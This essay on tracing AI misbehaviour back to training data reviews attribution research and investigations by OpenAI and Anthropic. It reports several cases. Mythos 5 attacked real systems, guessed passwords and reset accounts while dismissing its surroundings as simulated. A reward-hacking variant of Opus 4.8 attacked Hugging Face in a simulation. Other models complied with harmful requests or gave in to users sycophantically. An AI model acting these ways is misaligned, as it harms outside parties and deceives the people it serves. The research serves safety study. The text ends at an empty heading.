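Panda and colleagues define a training example's influence by whether anyone could detect its absence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether training includes a document, and a tester sees only a measurement of the result. The tester raises a false alarm with probability α, concluding that the document was missing when it was there, and misses a real removal with probability β. If no decision rule does better than guessing, the document's effect can't be distinguished from the random variation in training.

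Panda and colleagues summarise the two error rates in a single score:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A tester who detects half of all removals with a 5% false-alarm rate has a μ of about 1.64, and one who can only guess has a μ of 0.

A single score can't always show which document matters more. In one example, removing a data point raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who will retrain once should remove the point with the reliable effect, and a developer who will train many models and keep the best should remove the other.

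They argue that a single score is nevertheless enough in practice, because training consists of many small steps whose combined effect, in the limit, looks like a shift between two normal curves of equal width. But their theorem describes a tester who can see every step. For a tester who sees only the finished model, it sets an upper limit on how detectable a document's removal can be, and the change need not be a simple shift. A document that altered only the spread between runs, for example, would not produce one.

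Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the document and hundreds without it. The f-INE algorithm instead uses one run. At many points during training, it compares gradients from batches that contain the document with gradients from batches that don't, using variation within the run as a substitute for variation between runs.

To test f-INE, the researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds on data that included 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. Relative to their average size, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between seeds. The planted instructions provide a check on accuracy that stability alone can't, since a ranking by document length would be perfectly stable.

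One of those instructions was to write a story about Biden's childhood, and the answer was only subtly negative. LESS gave this example a score of 0.04 because its average gradient similarity was unremarkable. The similarity was unusually high at a few points in training, and f-INE gave the example a score of 2.64.

### From influence to the probability of a rare event

Investigations usually start with rare behaviour, so a more useful measure of influence would be the change in the probability that a score exceeds a threshold. This leads to the fraction of attributable risk (FAR). The step from distributional influence to FAR is our own, not a published method, but its formula comes from reliability engineering.

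Let Y be a trained model's score for some tendency, such as the log-odds that it invents a credit note in a month with a gap. The event is that training produces a model whose score is above a threshold t. If we reduce an example's weight by a small amount ε, the probability of the event changes at this rate:

dP(Y > t)/dε = p(t) × E[dY/dε | Y = t]

The first factor, p(t), is the density of models at the threshold. The second is the average response of the models at the threshold. A small change can alter the probability only by moving models across the threshold, so the responses of models elsewhere don't matter, whereas influence on the mean averages the response over all models. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) proves the two-factor identity for engineering problems, where the threshold might be the load at which a structure fails.

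Suppose scores across training runs follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 3. About 1 run in 740 produces a model above it, so p1 is 0.00135. The training data contain two suspicious sets of documents. One makes every model slightly more likely to invent paperwork, and removing it lowers the mean by 0.1. The other is ambiguous, so models learn forgery from it under some seeds and honesty under others. Removing it leaves the mean unchanged but cuts the standard deviation to 0.9.

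Without the nudging documents, the threshold is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean and p0 is 0.00097, so FAR is 0.28. Without the ambiguous documents, it is 3.33 standard deviations above the mean and p0 is 0.00043, so FAR is 0.68. The ambiguous documents account for more than twice as much of the event's probability, although their influence on the mean is zero. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 for both sets, so it doesn't distinguish them.

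The comparison depends on how rare the event is.

| Threshold | Probability with all the data | FAR for the nudging documents | FAR for the ambiguous documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The data that matter for a rare event can therefore differ from the data that matter on average. A developer who ranked documents by average influence would put the ambiguous set at the bottom and probably never test it.

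### Estimating the tail

The straight-line formula ranks the two sets of documents correctly in this example but overestimates their FARs. The density at the threshold is 0.00443. The average response there is −0.1 for the nudging documents and −0.3 for the ambiguous ones, whose removal moves every score a tenth of the way towards zero. The formula gives FARs of 0.33 and 0.98, while the exact values are 0.28 and 0.68. If removing the ambiguous documents cut the standard deviation to 0.85, the formula would give a FAR of 1.48, which is impossible. The formula assumes that models keep crossing the threshold at the initial rate, but fewer models remain near it as the distribution narrows.

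Counting events directly would take an enormous number of runs. Even among 500 models trained on all the data, there is a 51% chance that none would pass the threshold. Detecting the effect of the ambiguous documents with 80% probability would take about 16,000 models trained with them and 16,000 trained without. For the nudging documents, it would take about 124,000 models in each group.

A developer could instead look for a pattern among ordinary models. In the example, the response to removing the ambiguous documents is always −0.1 times the model's score, so a few dozen models might be enough to reveal the trend. Extending the trend to a model with a score of 3 assumes that extreme models follow the same pattern as typical ones. That may be false because an outlier can arise from a different process, as the loss spikes in van der Wal and colleagues' experiments suggest. The method also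 needs accurate estimates of individual models' responses, which influence functions seem to estimate less well than average responses.

The experiments so far also cover only a small part of the problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured full distributions only for small networks, and the test on Llama used three seeds and was limited to fine-tuning. None of these experiments measured an example's effect on the model's later training data, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts as part of the example's influence in reinforcement learning.

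## Can attribution find the data behind a whole pattern of behaviour?

Averaging over training runs makes influence estimates steadier, but they usually still concern one exact text. A developer who finds an invented credit note wants to know what made the model prone to forging paperwork, and would worry just as much about a forged receipt. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to find the training data behind a whole class of behaviour. Most of them also run a retraining test, in which they remove or change the data that a method identifies as the cause, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour changes.

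### From one output to a direction

When an investigator starts from a single output, the highest-scoring training examples often share only its words or topic. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, none of which explains why a model would recommend violence.

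Their method, also called Concept Influence, replaces the output with a direction inside the model. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for instance by subtracting the average activations for ordinary answers from the average for malicious ones. If v is the direction and a(x) is the list of activations for a text x, the strength of the trait in that text is:

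f(x) = vᵀa(x)

Concept Influence replaces the answer's log-probability in the influence formula with this f. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthened the trait, rather than how much it raised the probability of particular words. For the revenge answer, the top-scoring examples were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Choosing v amounts to defining the event, and it can go wrong in the same way. For example, a direction that mixed malice with bluntness would give high scores to blunt but harmless examples.

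To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained, and had an AI judge score how evil the new model's answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, while training on a small subset of highly ranked examples produced about 10.

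Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster scores by ignoring curvature and simplifying how weights affect activations. Projection difference measures how much more of the trait a training answer contains than the answer the model would have given on its own. The vector filter measures only the trait in the training answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The faster scores worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, which does not look malicious.

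On a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, Concept Influence had a small advantage. It did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little of the data, and better when they kept more than 10%. The vector filter did best. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that the filter ranked safest had an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on the full dataset, and followed instructions equally well.

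### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers often test attribution on faults they put into the data themselves. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, instead investigates a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. The Allen Institute for AI has published the model's training data and its checkpoints from before and after preference training. Both checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. But when the user added "(no more than 50 words)", the later checkpoint complied in 95% of attempts, while the earlier one still refused.

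Xiao and Aranguri had another AI model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 to which only the later version gave a harmful answer, and only when the request included a formatting instruction. For each request, they ran both versions' answers through the earlier version and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. They then averaged the 150 differences to get their probe, a direction representing the behaviour.

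They then did the same with the training data. Each of the 378,000 examples was a pair of answers to one prompt, one accepted and one rejected. They subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched the probe's.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The lowest-ranked pairs were the reverse, so the dataset encouraged both compliance and refusal. An AI grader had chosen the accepted answers, and it presumably often preferred an answer that complied to one that refused.

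Adding the probe to the earlier version's activations made it comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its responses to harmful requests without one. This confirms that the direction can produce the behaviour, but doesn't show that the top-ranked pairs taught it. To test that, Xiao and Aranguri repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint with altered data. They tested each new model on 120 requests from real conversations, with 100 answers to each.

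| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse mathematics |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

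Removing 8% of the data therefore left 37% of the harmful answers, which gives a probability ratio (PR) of 2.7 and a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of 0.63. The 78% estimates a different quantity, because swapping the labels compares the actual training with training that teaches the opposite lesson, whereas removal compares it with training that leaves the pairs out. The 84% is probably somewhat optimistic, since Xiao and Aranguri tried four ways of choosing which models to exclude, and each gave a different set.

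At 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than either a gradient-based method or an AI judge that rated how toxic each answer was. At the smallest size tested, both alternatives did better than the probe, so it is less suited to producing a short list of the pairs responsible. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the AI judge. These figures exclude the search for the 150 requests, which required sampling about 3.2 million answers. The gradient method also relied on that search.

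### Which bad advice causes misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave broadly, but the faulty examples may not all contribute equally. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterwards, about 45% of the model's answers to a varied set of test questions were misaligned.

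To represent the whole pattern, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had an AI judge score them from 0 to 9 for alignment. They weighted each answer by its score minus the average score for that question. If the average is 6, for example, an answer that scores 2 has a weight of −4 and one that scores 6 has a weight of 0. The weighting cancels out whatever all the answers share, such as being in English, and leaves what distinguishes the misaligned ones.

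The retraining tests used 12 runs for each version of the data, combining four sets of starting weights with three orderings of the examples. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

Yet the most influential fifth has a PR of only 0.45/0.40, or about 1.1, and a FAR of 0.11. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The choice of examples still matters, since one selected 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another only 20%. But if a random few hundred examples are enough to produce the misalignment, no particular few hundred are necessary, just as neither marksman was necessary in Pearl's example.

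Paulo and colleagues also compared influence scores with harmfulness ratings from WildGuard, a program that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Removing the 20% of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. When they mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, and better than influence scores did. But filtering by influence reduced misalignment at least as effectively as filtering by WildGuard's ratings.

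A method can therefore be excellent at recognising bad data and mediocre at measuring its effects. Tests that count only how many planted examples a method finds don't measure the second ability. In one such test, from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), ordinary influence functions almost never ranked planted harmful examples in their top ten, while a method based on activations and their gradients filled at least 99% of those places with them. However, only retraining without the top-ranked examples can show how much each of them contributed.

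Influence scores from one model also predicted another model's scores poorly. Scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples had more influence than others. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence score.

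### Tracing misalignment to pretraining

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the pretraining text that might make emergent misalignment possible. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into directions, called features, that are easier to interpret. In four open models, fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Strengthening one such feature directly in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

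That experiment is good evidence that the feature can cause the behaviour. To find out where such features came from, Vetter and colleagues sorted a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. Stories about villains, domination and coercion ranked near the top.

The link to these documents is only a correlation. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the researchers had to use similar web text and do not know whether any of the models were trained on these documents. They could have tested the link directly by removing such documents and pretraining again, but they could not afford to.

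Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the documents, which tests whether the text is enough to cause misalignment now, not whether it was necessary during pretraining. Models trained on lightly edited human-written documents gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time, often along with a great deal of incoherent text. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10% of the time after training on conversations that an AI model wrote using the documents as inspiration, compared with 4% for conversations inspired by random documents. Both the content and the form of the training text evidently matter. All the experiments used the same seed, so they don't show how much these rates vary between runs.

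### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the possible causes are the model's own responses during training. Nautiyal released the experiment with the planted word "QZXBT" as part of BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for testing attribution methods. The known cause is the set of responses that earned the bonus reward. In the closely matched experiment, retraining without such responses lowered the rate of the planted behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds.

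Nautiyal first tested whether gradients could find the training steps that contained these responses. The table shows what share of the top-ranked responses were among the known causes. The control again uses only the size of the gradient.

| Seed | Chance | Best targeted method | Gradient size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

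The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but the control matched or beat them on two of the three seeds. This is because the training algorithm samples several responses to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards, so the model learns nothing from a group of responses with equal rewards. The bonus created such differences. A large gradient therefore shows that the model learned something in that step, but not what it learned. Every method was close to chance among the early steps in which the model did learn.

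One reason is that all the responses in a step shared a single gradient, so no method could have told them apart. Scoring each response by its own gradient avoids this problem, but as described earlier, those scores changed with the seed and the sample of responses.

Only one signal was consistent across all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient for only the tokens of "QZXBT", not the whole response, and compared it with a target built from places where the model had actually used the word. The similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With an artificial target that put the word at the start of a reply, they were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11.

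A plausible explanation is that the few tokens that matter have little effect on the gradient of a long response. Someone investigating the credit note might therefore do better by analysing the tokens that state the false amount rather than the whole transcript. But this signal has not yet identified which responses taught the habit, and an invented word is much easier to locate than dishonesty throughout a piece of work.

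### Concentrated and diffuse causes

An attribution method ranks training examples, but sometimes no small set of examples is responsible for a behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines why OLMo 3 7B abandons correct answers under pressure. In each test, the model answered a question correctly and the user then objected, for instance by saying "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards, so preference training as a whole has a PR of 2.7 and a FAR of 0.63.

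The preference data contained no apparent cause of the sycophancy. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and the accepted answer did not wrongly give in to the user in any of those 11. Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them, but the model remained just as sycophantic.

The way the developers had produced the data explained this. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the accepted answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Preference training moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the accepted answers from the rejected ones. Those differences apparently include subtle traces of this tendency, even in answers about other subjects. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate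 of 35%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of answer-writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the models' sycophancy. Fine-tuning on the accepted answers alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, so the contrast between the two answers also matters.

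A cause is concentrated if removing a small, identifiable part of the data greatly reduces the behaviour, and diffuse if the behaviour comes from so many examples that removing any small group of them has little effect. Three of the retraining tests show causes ranging from concentrated to diffuse.

| Behaviour | Share of the data removed | FAR of the removed data |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests (OLMo 2) | 8% | 0.63 |
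| Misalignment from bad career advice (OLMo 3) | 20% | 0.11 |
| Giving in to users (OLMo 3) | 23% | About 0 |

For the sycophantic model, the fractions for the parts don't add up to the fraction for the whole. Preference training has a FAR of 0.63, but 75,000 pairs drawn at random from those the two Qwen models wrote were enough to produce the full effect. A developer could discard the rest, more than 70% of the dataset, without making the model less sycophantic.

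A failed filter is weak evidence that a cause is diffuse, because the method may have ranked the wrong examples. Blank and colleagues also tried a second selection method. With the model's usual training settings, the 25,000 pairs it chose produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random pairs. Their strongest evidence is that they could raise or lower sycophancy by changing which models wrote the answers while keeping the prompts the same.

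Filtering can also fail because the model learned the behaviour in an earlier stage of training. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning data behind habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words. Yet for most habits, removing the 10% of documents that any of their attribution methods ranked highest worked no better than removing a random 10%. The same methods had worked on data with planted faults. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, which suggests that the model already had them and that almost any fine-tuning would bring them out.

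The same dataset can contain both concentrated and diffuse causes. Before any training, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) searches preference data for clusters of examples likely to teach unwanted behaviour. In the dataset that Blank and colleagues studied, it found a cluster in which the accepted answer complied with a dangerous request because the user had presented it as fiction. Correcting for such examples restored the model's refusals. The same approach only partly reduced the model's tendency to invent web links and to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions.

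When a cause is spread across many documents, a developer needs to test something larger than a single document, such as the model that wrote the data, the rule that scored it or a whole stage of training. In the credit note case, the flawed verifier may have rewarded slightly dishonest bookkeeping in thousands of attempts, none of which contained an outright forgery. Removing the most influential attempts would then change very little, but retraining with a sound verifier could remove the tendency entirely.

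## What have developers found when they looked for causes in training?

Developers rarely publish investigations into what in training caused a fault in a model that people already use. OpenAI has published them for a verbal habit and a period of flattery, and Anthropic has published one for the reasoning behind Mythos 5's attacks on outside systems. Both companies could inspect the real training data and rewards, but the faults did not arise in planned experiments, and in each case several parts of the training had changed at once.

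### The goblins

In November 2025 users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its new model, GPT-5.1, for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers and asked colleagues to check those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%.

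A rise of 175% means the word had become 2.75 times as common. If nothing but the model had changed, the switch to GPT-5.1 would account for 64% of the mentions, but the two models differed in far more than one reward. The researcher had also picked the words because they stood out. Word frequencies vary from one model to the next, so people who check the words they have noticed will tend to find a rise.

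A better clue came a few months later with GPT-5.4, which mentioned goblins even more. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality was instructed to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities.

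OpenAI then examined the reinforcement learning, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, which the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion during training. It concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. It also described how the habit could reinforce itself, because developers reuse a model's outputs as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next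 model, GPT-5.5, found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

The search also turned up mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as an expression that recurs with little connection to what the conversation needs, and notes that frequency alone can't identify one. Mentioning a frog in an answer about ponds is not a tic, so even counting a single word requires defining which uses count.

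OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so for that model the company added an instruction to Codex that banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

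### What the goblin figures measure

Suppose 100,000 responses contain 1,000 mentions of goblins. Then 667 of them are in the 2,500 Nerdy responses, or about 0.27 per response, and 333 are in the other 97,500, or about 0.0034 per response. Mentions are therefore about 78 times as frequent under the Nerdy personality. At the rate found elsewhere, the Nerdy responses would have contained about 9 mentions, so the other 658, or about 66% of all mentions, are excess.

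This is an estimate of what the Nerdy setting contributed while people were using ChatGPT. It may be too high, because users chose the setting themselves, and those who do may ask more questions about fantasy games. It is not an estimate of what the reward contributed during training, because a model that had never received the reward would probably also mention more goblins when told to be playful and strange.

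OpenAI's own tracking shows that the factor of 78 has little to do with the reward. If training multiplies both rates by the same number, the ratio between them doesn't change. For example, the Nerdy rate could have tripled from 0.09 to 0.27 while the other rate tripled from 0.0011 to 0.0034, with the ratio staying at about 78. The reward might then account for two-thirds of the mentions in both settings, but comparing the settings wouldn't reveal it.

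The table shows two invented versions of what would have happened without the reward. Both are compatible with the published shares.

| Training | Nerdy mentions | Other mentions | Total | FAR for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the reward (actual) | 667 | 333 | 1,000 | – |
| Without it, if the instructions matter most | 500 | 300 | 800 | 0.20 |
| Without it, if the reward matters most | 40 | 110 | 150 | 0.85 |

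In the last row, the reward caused 223 of the mentions outside the Nerdy setting, none of which are included in the 66% figure. The comparison group had also picked up the habit, which makes the reward look less important than it was, while the effect of the instructions themselves makes it look more important.

The audit of the rewards is more direct evidence, since it compares outputs for the same task. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest number that can produce 76.2% (16 out of 21). If creatures had no effect on the reward and each dataset were a coin toss, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur about once in 75 audits. However, answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and may have scored higher for that reason. OpenAI could check this without any training by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers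 and scoring them again.

The parallel rise is harder to interpret, because the habit could have spread from the Nerdy setting, or something else in training, such as recycled answers full of goblins, could have raised both rates at once. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in use and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. So the habit could persist without the setting, although it may have needed the reward to start.

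A retraining test could show whether the Nerdy reward, the recycled answers or both caused the goblins. OpenAI would start from a checkpoint saved before the reward was introduced and train copies under four conditions: with both the reward and the recycled answers, with each alone, and with neither. It would use several random seeds for each condition and count mentions of goblins with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI has reported no such comparison. Its fix removed the reward and filtered the data together, so fewer goblins in a later model wouldn't show which change had worked.

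Outside researchers can study part of the problem on small models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a fine-tuning dataset made by having a model with 4 billion parameters answer 10,000 ordinary prompts, with instructions to be nerdy and always include a goblin. Training on such answers can show how a habit spreads to other settings. But the goblins in this dataset come from an explicit instruction instead of OpenAI's reward, so it can't show whether the reward would have started the habit.

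There is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, and this very likely had some effect on the model. It is unknown how much of the habit would have developed without that reward.

### The flattery of GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a fault with no single telltale word. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

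OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. It lists changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

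An invented example shows how separate tests could miss this. Suppose the primary reward takes one point off a flattering answer, and three new rewards each add 0.4. With one new reward, a flattering answer still loses 0.6 points overall, and with two it loses 0.2. With all three it gains 0.2, so training starts to encourage flattery. Each new reward passes when tested alone, but removing any one of them from the full update would prevent the fault. If this is the only way the fault can arise, each new reward has a FAR of 1, although none is sufficient by itself.

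Going back to the earlier version of GPT-4o let OpenAI compare the model with and without the whole update. The comparison is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but not that the thumbs-up reward did. To separate the effects of three changes and all their interactions, OpenAI would have had to train eight versions, preferably with several seeds of each. It reported no such experiment and had no sycophancy test among its pre-release checks, so it published no rates from which to calculate a probability ratio. OpenAI was suitably cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that the changes "may have played a part".

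### Mythos 5 and the simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation into biased reasoning, its term for a model interpreting evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. In the most serious of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 had kept describing the internet as a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of this behaviour.

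The company first built 12 test scenarios and ran each five times per model. An AI grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). One example of severe bias was a model's reasoning that publishing a package to a software registry did not really count as attacking the registry.

Anthropic then looked for milder versions in the reinforcement learning of five models. A classifier flagged training episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the model recognised a constraint, justified ignoring it and acted against it. The table shows the rate of flagged episodes alongside the finished models' average scores in the test scenarios.

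| Model | Flagged early in training | Midway | Late | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | About 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | About 4 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | About 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% | About 1.6 |

No model's rate was higher at the end of training than at the beginning. Anthropic infers that training did not consistently encourage the habit, since a rewarded behaviour should become more common. But the overall rate can fall even if training on a small group of tasks encourages the behaviour. Suppose 1% of episodes come from faulty tasks, and the rate rises from 5% to 50% in those episodes but falls from 3.4% to 1.5% in the rest. The overall rate would still fall from 3.4% to 2.0%, as it did for Mythos 5. The rate might also have fallen further without the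 suspected cause, and only another training run could show that.

The rate of the milder habit doesn't predict the test scores well. Opus 5 had the highest rate late in training but nearly the lowest test score, while Mythos 5 had the lowest rate and a much worse score. The comparison is rough because each model trained on a different mix of tasks, but it gives no reason to think the flagged episodes produced the severe bias.

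Most of those episodes also looked little like the incident. In Mythos 5's training, 42.1% of them involved the model deciding that the tests wouldn't check something, and 0.5% involved a claim that the situation wasn't real. Anthropic searched separately for reckless or dishonest acts that the model had excused by calling its surroundings simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, mostly in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. Some of these tasks were faulty and couldn't be solved, and the model responded by, for example, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts.

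The websites in those tasks really were simulated, so the model was right about that. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in artificial settings may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, the cause is spread across many episodes. Both harmless and reckless episodes could teach the assumption, so a search for bad episodes would miss most of the cause.

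### Two forks and an earlier decision

Anthropic also compared two training runs that started from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. One became the released model, while the other trained on a wider range of alignment environments, which are tasks designed to teach a model to respect limits. In one type of environment, something legitimately blocks the task, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

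The average bias score was 5.2 when the two training runs split, 4.1 in the released model, and 2.8 in the fork with more alignment environments. Ordinary training therefore lowered the score by 1.1 points, and the extra environments were associated with a further fall of 1.3 points.

This is the best evidence in the investigation, but it comes from one training run per arm. The 12 seeds Anthropic mentions appear to be the 12 test scenarios, not repeated training runs. The gap of 1.3 is convincing only if forks differ little by chance, and Anthropic doesn't report how much they differ on this score. If the standard deviation between forks were 0.2 points, chance would almost never produce such a gap. If it were 0.5, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

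If the gap is real, it shows that more alignment environments would have reduced the bias, which is useful for training the next model. It doesn't show where the bias came from. Aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin, and the model at the fork was already more biased than either of its successors. A lower average also doesn't necessarily mean a proportionate fall in the probability of an attack, which depends on the most extreme cases.

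Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first was trained on an early set of alignment environments. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the environments was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

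The comparison can't establish this, because the second version also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask questions might well be less likely to stop and ask whether a target is real. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by training versions with only one of the changes. The later fork doesn't separate them, because it was used to test a broader set of environments than the one the company had removed.

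Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It trained a variant of an older model, Opus 4.8, to do this. The variant carried out a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, in 38% of runs, whereas the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. Such training can therefore lead a model to carry out such an attack. But Mythos 5 never carried out that attack either, so the experiment doesn't show that reward hacking caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

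Anthropic reported no definitive root cause, and its evidence would not have justified naming one. It had found a probable remedy and several plausible contributors, but it had not tested any contributor by training a version of Mythos 5 from the start without it. It also couldn't explain why the problem was so severe in this model when older models had similar or worse scores in the test scenarios.

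### Why the goblins were easier to trace

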